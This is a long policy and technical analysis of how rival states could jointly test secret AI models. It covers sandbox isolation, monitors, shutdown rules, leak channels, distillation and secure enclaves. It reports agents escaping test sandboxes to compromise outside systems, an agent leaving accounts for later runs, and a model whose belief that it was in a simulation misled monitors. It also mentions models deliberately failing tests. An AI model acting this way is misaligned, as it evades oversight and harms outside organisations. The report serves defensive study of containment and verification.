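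Network separation determines where an agent's traffic can go. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) recommended a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for all traffic, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Such a list works only if no permitted destination provides a route to others outside the list. OpenAI's package service did provide such a route, and the company is now building networks in which a single compromised service does not by itself open a route to the internet. Someone must also confirm that the network's actual configuration matches the written rules. Anthropic now requires this check before every evaluation, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection.

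A sealed network cuts the agent off from the search engines, manuals and software downloads that a real attacker would use. Testers can replace some of these with simulated internet services, such as a copy of a package registry, a mock mail server and invented company websites, which removes the ordinary reasons for needing a connection. But the simulation has to include whatever the agent will need, and testers cannot list that in advance for an open-ended attack. Software copies also go out of date, so an attack that depends on a release newer than the copy will fail even if the model is capable of carrying it out.

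Another drawback of simulating the internet is that models that meet many fake internets may treat the real one as fake. One of Anthropic's research models spent much of a run checking whether its internet was genuine and concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. Invented domain names can cause a similar problem because, as Irregular points out, somebody may register a matching domain after the test is built. Simulated services can therefore supplement a sealed network but are a poor substitute for one.

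Credentials are the passwords and digital tokens that open other systems. If the credentials used to run a test expire after a few hours and work for only one run, an agent that steals one gains little, provided every system checks the expiry date and the agent cannot obtain a replacement. Anthropic recommends keeping the keys for the connection to the model outside the test environment. Inside the mock network, however, short-lived passwords would be unrealistic, since real companies often leave old ones in place. Testers can plant old passwords there as long as they open nothing outside the mock network.

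Single-use machines and accounts also protect the statistics by helping to keep test runs independent. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. If an agent starts with an earlier agent's notes, its results depend partly on the earlier run.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other layers miss, but the monitor has to tell a forbidden attack from a permitted one. Irregular found this difficult because the logs of a hacking test are mostly hacking, and because incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If one run in 10,000 involved an escape, a monitor that caught every escape but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. Watching where traffic goes is much easier than judging what an agent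 intends, particularly if no traffic should leave at all.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviours reliably. Blocking makes the test somewhat less realistic, though, since an agent whose commands fail for no apparent reason may work out that it is being tested.

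The last layer is a control that ends the run. It limits the damage after an alarm, provided that the alarm comes in time, somebody with authority responds, and the agent cannot reach the switch. AISI terminated every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, so almost all of the delay was in detection. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even half an hour may be too long, since 15 systems ran Mythos 5's package in about an hour. Anthropic's live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then calls a human. However, this also ends some legitimate runs early, which is a nuisance when a run lasts 15 hours and biases the results if it tends to happen just before the agent succeeds.

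### A disconnected site or a filtered connection

A disconnected facility has no cable or radio link to the outside, so an agent inside it cannot connect to an outside server, however good it is at hacking. People and storage devices are still possible routes out, so guards have to control them. A filtered connection lets selected traffic through, so its safety depends on the filter, every permitted destination, and the people who edit the list of destinations.

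The disconnected site is also easier to inspect, which matters when the two states distrust each other. Chinese inspectors could trace every cable in the room and bring instruments to detect radio signals. With a filtered connection, they would also have to examine the filter's software and then confirm that nobody changed it later. Any packet that left a disconnected site would be a violation, so the two sides would not have to argue about whether it was part of a legitimate download.

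Anthropic recommends allowing the sandbox a single outside connection, to the model's interface, so that commands run in the sandbox while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The main drawback of having no connection at all is that the host has to bring the weights, and enough computers to run them, into a building that the rival's inspectors also enter. This raises the risk that someone will steal the weights.

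Disconnecting the site also makes the tests less realistic. Irregular calls controlled internet access critical at times, because real attackers rely on the internet. The lack of access matters more when a model fails. An internet connection could hardly have made GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy more alarming. If the model had failed 12 times, though, an inspector could reasonably have objected that a real attacker would have looked something up.

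The two sides could therefore start on a disconnected site stocked with software packages and manuals, which would meet much of AISI's original reason for opening the connection. If the agent succeeded there, they would not need a live connection. If it failed, staff could ask what files it lacked, check them and carry them in for another round. This would be slow, and the agent could not improvise as it would online, but the two sides would have to consider a live connection only if doubt remained. A model that had failed offline could still do harm online. The Claude models compromised their targets with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so a connection would still need every other layer of protection.

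### Who may stop a joint run

When an agent escapes from an ordinary test, the developer has to apologise to the affected company. An agent that escapes from a joint test could reach a hospital or ministry in the other country, where defenders would see an intrusion from an American facility and might mistake it for an American attack. This could happen even if the agent had not chosen a Chinese target. Mythos 5 eventually entered a security company's systems without having identified the company beforehand, because the company had installed the package.

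Each delegation should be able to stop a run alone, but restarting it should require both. A false alarm would waste some hours of testing, but if either delegation could veto a stop, an attack could continue while they argued. The run could halt automatically unless consoles on both sides keep sending an approval signal. The US agencies similarly recommend a shutdown policy for monitor outages, and they want operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Stopping a run should first cut outside connections, then freeze the machines rather than erase them, so that both sides can investigate what happened.

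A party that can stop a run can also influence the test's result. Suppose the host stops three of 62 runs, citing an alarm, and the agent fails in the other 59. If the testers discard the stopped runs, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just under 5%. If the agent would have succeeded in all three, counting them raises the bound to 12%. The host therefore has a motive to declare an emergency whenever the agent is doing well. The inspector could stop runs that are going badly for the agent, to prevent a reassuring number of failures from accumulating.

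The delegations could agree to count a run that the host stops as a success for the agent and to replace a run that the inspector stops. But the host may then hesitate to stop a run in a real emergency, because doing so would count against it. The rule could exempt stops triggered automatically by traffic at the boundary, since neither side chooses their timing, and let a joint review clear the host when its alarm was genuine. The delegations would need to settle this before the first run.

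Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already sent out, so the host also has to warn the other state. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later, on 20 July. A government that found the same kind of intrusion in a ministry might have retaliated by then. The host cannot rely on the victim to complain first, because two of the organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

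The host should send the notice without waiting for an explanation of the incident. Anthropic's first public account missed one incident and gave a diagnosis that the company later revised, even though the company had the full cooperation of its own staff. A first message could contain only the time, the addresses the agent contacted, any stolen credentials known so far and whether the run has stopped, with a fuller account to follow. The AI-incident channel that Washington and Beijing have announced could carry it. Inspectors on site would also need their own meter at the boundary, or the host alone could decide whether there was anything to report.

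A joint procedure should require notice whenever anything crosses the boundary, whatever the cause. The American guidance defines a control incident more narrowly, as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary caused it by planting instructions or building a backdoor into the model. In a joint test the inspector supplies some of the tasks, so an American host could blame an escape on hidden instructions in a Chinese file and conclude that no control incident had occurred.

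Both sides would also need access to records covering a longer period than the incident itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, covers transcripts from beyond the dates of its incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a tester who discovers a faulty configuration months later can tell which runs used it. In a joint test, a preserved record of each run's configuration would let the inspector identify those runs without relying on the host's memory.

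Such records would also make it harder to abuse the notice procedure. A government could launch a cyberattack and then falsely report that a model had escaped the sandbox and carried it out. If the boundary meter shows no outgoing traffic at the time of the attack, or the site was disconnected, the other side has good reason to reject that claim.

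## Protecting each side's secrets

A meter at the boundary measures network traffic, but a secret can also leave in a repair technician's bag or an inspector's memory. How best to protect a secret depends largely on its size. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them hard to smuggle out, while the level of capability that a government considers dangerous may be a single number that anyone can memorise.

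### What each side has to hide

The host worries most about the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why. Recreating a model takes the developer's data, its methods and huge amounts of computing power. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is also secret, but it is harder to protect because it is much smaller and more employees have to know it.

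Training methods are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that this know-how sits in code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or limiting where complete secrets are kept and who has access to them. This is fairly easy in a joint test, since nobody needs the training methods to run a finished model. The host can keep the training code and the researchers who wrote it away from the test site. But the inference code, the software that runs the model, has to be on site, and it may reveal the architecture and the techniques that reduce the cost of running the model.

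The inspector has to protect its test questions and any classified thresholds. For example, if American officials learned that China considered even a 1% success rate intolerable for attacks on a certain network, they could infer that China did not expect its defenders to notice a hundred attempts.

The choice of tasks can also reveal what the inspecting state knows about its own weaknesses. If Chinese inspectors ask to test the AI on attacks against one make of power-station controller, the host can guess that this make worries them. The inspectors could hide ten real tasks among ninety decoys, but the test would then need ten times as many runs.

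Limits on data flow protect the host much better than the inspector, because the host's most valuable secret is an enormous amount of data and the inspector's secrets are all small. The inspector therefore has to reveal its tasks as late as possible, have the copies destroyed afterwards, and assume that the host remembers every task it saw.

### Five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 extends this to criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 to most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and offered them as a starting point.

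A joint test needs SL5, because the inspector is one of the most capable states and a secret American model would be a top-priority target. The most detailed recent guidance is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the laboratories. The task force plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for several years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The network it proposes has no outside connection. Within that network, the model weights sit in an isolated zone that runs only approved, signed code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

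Laboratories appear to be some years away from this. The task force wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in current AI chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not intended to withstand physical attack. A host that lets a rival's experts into the building would need protection against such attacks. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

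Laboratories don't publish their security level, so outsiders cannot measure the gap directly. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier report that found neither data centres nor laboratories secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states ranked first in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights, which engineers still have to design, ranked eighth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular and that it could profit from several of the recommendations. But Irregular does not sell deterrence, so this conflict of interest hardly explains why deterrence ranked first.

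RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that proven technology is already good enough to build an SL5 data centre that only runs trained models. Such a centre would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The task force also wants to protect training and research, so the two positions are compatible. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is about what engineers could build.

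A joint test could work with limited connectivity. Fixed software is harder because inspectors want to try new tools, but those tools could run in a separate test room with the mock network, while the weights and inference code stay in a locked weights room. Text would pass between the two rooms over a narrow link. Restricted physical access is the hardest condition to meet because a joint test is meant to let the rival in.

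### Leak channels and controls

| Channel | How a secret could leave | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An inspector memorises a screen or recruits an employee | Constant escort, two people present at all times, no phones or cameras |
| Network | Somebody copies weights or test tasks over a cable | No outside connection, one-way links for incoming data, a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| Storage media | A drive leaves with files still on it | Encryption, a joint inventory, verified erasure or destruction |
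| Electromagnetic and power signals | A receiver outside the room picks up traces of the computation | Shielded walls, a conditioned power supply, wired equipment only |
| Maintenance | A technician removes a part, or fits one that records data | Escorted repairs, inspection of new parts, old parts that never leave |
| The model's answers | An inspector collects enough text to train another model | Limits on the text that leaves, no access to word probabilities |

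Thiergart and colleagues recommend many of these controls for a laboratory that wants to exclude outsiders, but in a joint test some of them would hinder the inspectors.

Escorts cause the least trouble. The draft lets only the most thoroughly vetted staff enter protected areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs. Chinese inspectors would never qualify, so they would always have an escort. They could check the weights room before the weights arrived and then stay in the test room. The host should also restrict which employees meet them, because a visit could help the rival's intelligence service identify people worth recruiting.

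Inspectors' instruments are a bigger problem. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from protected areas, but inspectors want their own traffic meter and a receiver to search for hidden transmitters. A receiver sensitive enough to find a transmitter may also pick up signals from the processors. The inspectors could sweep the site before the weights arrived and leave every instrument behind for good, but they would lose some expensive equipment and could not examine it at home for tampering.

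Screening incoming data conflicts with keeping the test tasks secret. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate area until the laboratory has screened it for content designed to manipulate a model, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. An American host that screened the Chinese tasks would learn them before the test. The two sides could instead send the tasks straight to the test room over a data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The host would have to accept that a task might manipulate the model, and rely on containment to limit the damage. It would lose less protection than it seems, because Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

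When the test is over, the inspectors' tasks are still on the host's machines. To verify erasure, inspectors can fill a drive that stores C bits with C random bits of their own and then read them all back. If every bit is correct, the drive has no room left for the old files. But this works only if C is the drive's true capacity, and many drives have spare areas that the computer cannot access. Destroying the drives in front of both delegations would be simpler. Broken parts, which would ordinarily go back to the manufacturer for repair, could be destroyed the same way.

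The delegations would still want a record of the test in case of a dispute. They could keep one encrypted copy, including the inspector's tasks, in a safe on the site and split the key so that neither side could read the copy alone.

### Capping what leaves

A cap on outgoing data exploits the size of the weights. If a model has P parameters stored at b bits each, and hardware limits the outgoing rate to R bits per second, then copying the whole model takes at least

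T = P × b / R

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or about 25 years at 10 kilobits per second. A set of 20 pass-or-fail answers reveals at most 20 bits. Even a traitor who rigged all the answers to send a coded message could choose among only about a million messages (2^20). The host would have to release the answers in a fixed order and at a fixed time, because order and timing could also carry a message.

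The cap works even if no one notices the theft. It also looks practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar limit for another purpose: letting 128 connected chips answer text queries while keeping them from joining a large training run elsewhere. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

The agent sends its commands over the link between the weights room and the test room, so the link has to carry more than verdicts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British cyber range used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, this is about 1.2 billion bits, an average of 22 kilobits per second. Thirty parallel runs would need about 670 kilobits per second. These are upper limits, since many of the tokens were input to the model rather than output.

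At that rate, a thief with full control of the link could copy the weights in about 138 days. But 300 such runs, thirty at a time, would take less than a week, and at most about 5% of the weights could get through in that time. The host should therefore cap the total data sent as well as the rate, and cut the link once the test is over. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend tracking how much data leaves, though their draft does not yet specify thresholds.

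Compression weakens the protection that an output cap gives a model's weights. Someone who could reduce the weights to four bits each would halve the time needed to extract them, though this might lower the model's quality. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that people need from it.

A bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key passes through a 10-kilobit-per-second link in about 0.03 seconds. If the rival already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a drive that someone failed to destroy, it needs only the key to decrypt them. The architecture, the test tasks and a classified threshold are also small enough to leak despite the cap.

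### Distillation and the number of queries

A rival may be able to get much of a model's value without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions x, stores its answers y, and then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−log q(y | x)

added up over all the stored pairs, where q(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. The student does not become a copy of the teacher, but it improves at whatever the questions covered. The technique is common and often legitimate. As Shepard (2026) notes in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, developers can use it to make a more efficient version of their own model.

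In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that the companies hid their identity behind intermediaries and particularly sought the models' written reasoning.

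China rejected the accusation as "groundless", as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This discrepancy does not show that the broader accusation is false. Whether or not it is true, American negotiators will have it in mind when a Chinese delegation asks to run a secret model hundreds of times.

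They would have good reason to hesitate. Three hundred runs of 73.1 million tokens each come to about 22 billion tokens. Even if the model wrote only a tenth of those, it would produce more than 2 billion, which is on the scale of the alleged campaigns. The text might also be unusually valuable, since it would come from a model without safeguards and show in detail how that model attacks a network.

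The delegations could limit the number of queries, as RAND's 2024 report recommends for each set of login credentials from SL3 upwards. But if the model failed all 20 of 20 permitted runs, the upper bound on its success rate would still be about 14%, compared with 1% after 300 straight failures. The delegations could instead allow all 300 runs and limit the text that leaves the building. If the inspectors take home only 300 pass-or-fail results, they have almost nothing on which to train a student model, however much text the tested model produced. The inspectors' computers must also stay behind, because they could hold the text or a student model trained on it.

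Another common defence, subtly altering the model's answers, would ruin the test. The three agencies advise American companies to do this when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. If the host could do the same in a joint test, Chinese inspectors could not tell whether an attack failed because of the model's limits or the host's interference. The host would therefore have to give up altering answers, which makes it more important to control where the text goes.

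The model's written reasoning should also stay on site. Thiergart and colleagues point out that removing it from outgoing text saves bandwidth. It also denies a rival some of the best training material. Inspectors should still be able to read the reasoning in the test room to check whether the model failed a test on purpose.

### Releasing a verdict, a score or transcripts

For 300 runs, the possible forms of disclosure differ enormously in size:

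| What the inspectors take home | Most information it can carry | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, such as "below 5%" | 1 bit | Check whether the model meets the agreed limit |
| A score, such as 3 successes out of 300 | About 8 bits | Calculate their own bounds and compare versions |
| The result of every run | 300 bits | See which tasks the model solved |
| Full transcripts | About 370 billion bits | Re-examine the scoring, and possibly train another model |

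A pass/fail verdict can hide whether a model is capable of an attack. With 300 runs, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5% if they see anywhere from zero to eight successes. Zero successes would suggest that the model may be unable to carry out the attack, whereas eight would prove that it can. Reporting the number of successes would reveal that difference while disclosing about seven more bits than the verdict alone. However, these scores would show the rival how fast the host is progressing if they were reported for successive models, and the results of individual runs would also show in which areas.

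For a cyberattack test, a score is probably the best result for the inspectors to send home. They could use it to calculate how well an attacker would do with more attempts, and it would reveal almost nothing about how to carry out the attack. The host might insist on a verdict instead if it considered its rate of progress a military secret.

Inspectors would still want to check the scoring against the transcripts on site, but nobody could read them all, since a run of 73.1 million tokens is about 55 million words. Inspectors could pick some runs at random and concentrate on the evidence that decides the score, such as whether the agent obtained the right password hash. If the host had recorded 15 of 300 successes as failures, a random sample of 59 runs would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them.

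Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. A 1,000-word summary carries only about 23,000 bits, so it could leave the site without giving away much training material. But both delegations would have to trust the model that wrote it. A summary could also include the one command that made an attack work, so each side should be able to read it and object before it leaves. Brundage and colleagues also propose redacted reports for outsiders and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Two rivals could adapt this by sending the redacted version to both capitals and keeping the full record in the safe.

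Even verdicts can reveal an inspector's secret threshold. Suppose the host knows its models' success rates and the inspector says only whether each rate is acceptable. The host could submit a model with a rate of about 50%, then one at 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and continue to halve the range. With seven models, it could find the threshold to within one percentage point. The inspector would do better to agree on an open threshold somewhat stricter than its classified one, even though a few models its government could have tolerated would then fail.

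## Running a secret test on a secret model with confidential computing

Locked rooms and data caps limit what people can take out of a joint test, but one computer still has to hold both the host's weights and the inspector's tasks, and its owner might be able to read both. Outside evaluators already face a milder version of this problem. If they test a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read their questions, and developers rarely hand over the weights instead. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights just to keep a benchmark private.

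Confidential computing means processing data inside a secure enclave, where the machine's owner cannot read it. Engineers developed it for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. The technique must do more in a joint test, because two parties have secrets and one of them may control the building that houses the machine.

### What the enclave hides and what the chip signs

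An enclave gives its user two guarantees, which Trask, Messing and colleagues call privacy and veracity. To provide privacy, the chip generates a temporary key when the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

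Veracity means that the owner cannot promise to run one program and quietly run another. To prevent this, the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key, and publishes a certificate for the public half. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A common way to combine the hashes is

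m(i) = H( m(i−1) ‖ H(L(i)) )

where L(i) is the i-th layer and ‖ joins two strings. A change in any layer changes the final value, m. The chip then signs a report that contains m, a public encryption key pk that the enclave has just created, and a random number n that the inspector has just sent.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives such a report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, m must equal the value the recipient expects, and n must be the number the recipient sent, which prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old report. If all three checks pass, the inspector can encrypt the tasks with pk, and only the enclave running the expected software can decrypt them.

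The inspector also needs to know what value of m to expect. Ideally, all the software above the chip's own firmware is public and compiles to exactly the same file every time. Chinese engineers could then build it in Beijing, compute m themselves and compare. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that without this property, a user can see that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. The firmware itself is closed, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for that part.

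Even a perfect attestation supports only a narrow claim. Bicakci writes of AI-assisted grant reviews that attestation certifies that the correct model processed an unaltered input in the correct environment, but not that the model made a good decision. In a joint test, it could show that the model with hash h solved 3 of 300 tasks under an agreed program. It could not show whether the program elicited the model's best performance.

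### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose that Chinese inspectors have 300 secret questions about attacking power-station controllers and want to know how many a secret American model can answer. This problem resembles a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each send the enclave their encrypted balance. The enclave would output who is richer and delete everything.

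The delegations begin by approving the code. This is harder than in the puzzle because each side wants to hide part of its own program. The code that runs the model contains the host's trade secrets, and the scoring code may contain the inspector's answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages if the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages comply.

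This prevents hidden code from sending the inspector's questions out of the enclave, but it doesn't show that the code runs the model correctly. The host could use ordinary arithmetic to make the model's answers worse whenever a question concerns industrial controllers. The inspector could also cheat if its hidden scoring code can access the weights, by writing pieces of them into the "score", which leaves the enclave legitimately. The host therefore still needs to strictly limit the length of the result.

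One party then starts the enclave, and both request an attestation, each using its own random numbers. In the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, starting the enclave gives that party only the power to turn it off. That party might also choose a machine with old firmware whose flaws it knows how to exploit. The signed report reflects the firmware version, so the other party can reject firmware that is too old. But it cannot screen out flaws it doesn't know about or tell when a report was signed with a stolen key.

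Next, the host encrypts its weights and the inspectors encrypt their questions so that only the enclave can read them. The host could load a weaker model. The hash would identify the file, but somebody would still have to show that the file matches the model the host actually uses. The inspectors could also hide malicious instructions in their questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs the model and the test code in an additional sandbox inside the enclave, so that neither can tamper with the enclave's own software.

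While the test runs, neither side can watch the answers. Whoever controls the building can still measure how long each step takes and how much power the machine draws, or cut its power. But hiding the interim results makes it harder to stop a test selectively, because the host has to guess whether the model is doing well.

The enclave then releases the agreed output, say "3 out of 300", to the recipients the parties named in advance. The inspectors could learn more about the model by requesting many tests with slightly different questions, so the host should limit the number of tests as well as the length of each result. The host cannot secretly repeat the test until it gets a better score, because it never had the questions. The enclave should leave no data behind when it shuts down, and the next test should run in a new enclave.

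Finally, the chip signs a record that ties the result to the inputs:

σ = Sign( H(W), H(C), H(D), R )

where W is the weights, C the code, D the questions and R the result. Schnabl and colleagues publish such records in a log that anyone can check. Their text describes the result as part of the signed record, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing step. An implementation for rival states would have to sign R too, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine signature. With that fixed, neither side could alter the result afterwards, although either could exaggerate what it means.

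### Three trials

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried such a procedure with the British institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was small and used no real secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 AI chip and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. Participants used OpenMined's PySyft software to submit and approve code. Each side also provided a fake version of its secret file, so a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real one.

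With everybody on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, put the run at "under two hours", which is consistent with the shorter figure but much less precise. The trial did not protect everything a real one would have to. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, though not the dataset, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

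Two friendly organisations took nearly half an hour to approve a test of five public questions, so rival delegations with real secrets would probably need weeks. Faster chips would hardly speed up the approval.

*Attestable Audits* comes from four computer scientists at Cambridge. They used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which run on ordinary processors without AI chips. They tested Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, storing its 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each to fit it into the available memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. The table gives their results on the general-knowledge benchmark, along with cost and speed.

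| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Same hourly price, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| AI chip with 16-bit weights, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost as 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but by their own figures that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the cost, so the full ratio is about 48. The prototype shows that the protocol works on short benchmarks, but at 1.84 tokens per second, the 73.1 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British cyber range would take around 460 days, if reading a token took as long as writing one. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on AI chips could bring the overhead down to about a factor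 of five.

The lower accuracy may matter more to an inspector. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the first and last rows to the reduced precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. In a preparatory step of their protocol, an enclave makes the smaller version from the full model and signs a statement that it did so. The statement proves where the smaller model came from, but not that it is equally capable. In a test for dangerous abilities, a compressed model would tend to look safer than the original, to the host's advantage.

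In the first trial with real secrets on both sides, in 2026, Google tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, self-harm and other hazards. The enclave consisted of one H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions on the same model.

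According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded its run and gave Google a confidential report, but no safety score became public, so outsiders cannot judge the results. The trial is evidence that lawyers and security staff at a large developer will put a commercial model's weights into such a system. Trask, Messing and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. They give the enclave's computing overhead as below 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 measurements rather than from the trial.

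The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim. Parts of the software that ran Gemini remained proprietary, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything or confirm that all of it used only permitted operations. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation. The trial therefore protected AVERI well against an accidental leak of its questions into Google's training data, but much less against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

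| Trial | Whom the model's owner had to trust | Whom the evaluator had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute | AMD and Nvidia for the chips, Microsoft and Nvidia for checking the attestation, OpenMined for the software | The same companies and OpenMined |
| *Attestable Audits* | Amazon, as chip maker and cloud provider | Amazon, in both roles |
| Google and AVERI | Intel, Nvidia and OpenMined, and AVERI with the model's answers | Intel, Nvidia and OpenMined, and Google as cloud provider, checker of the attestation and author of the code that AVERI could not inspect |

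A Chinese delegation in AVERI's place would have little reason to accept the last cell. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe an enclave as secure if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against the user, but in their trial the cloud provider was also the company under test.

The host would object instead that the full text of the answers left the enclave. The general design releases only aggregate results, but in this trial AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. The answers to 300 short questions contain little text, but those from a long test would give a rival the training material that the host wanted to keep in the building.

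### When the attacker controls the room

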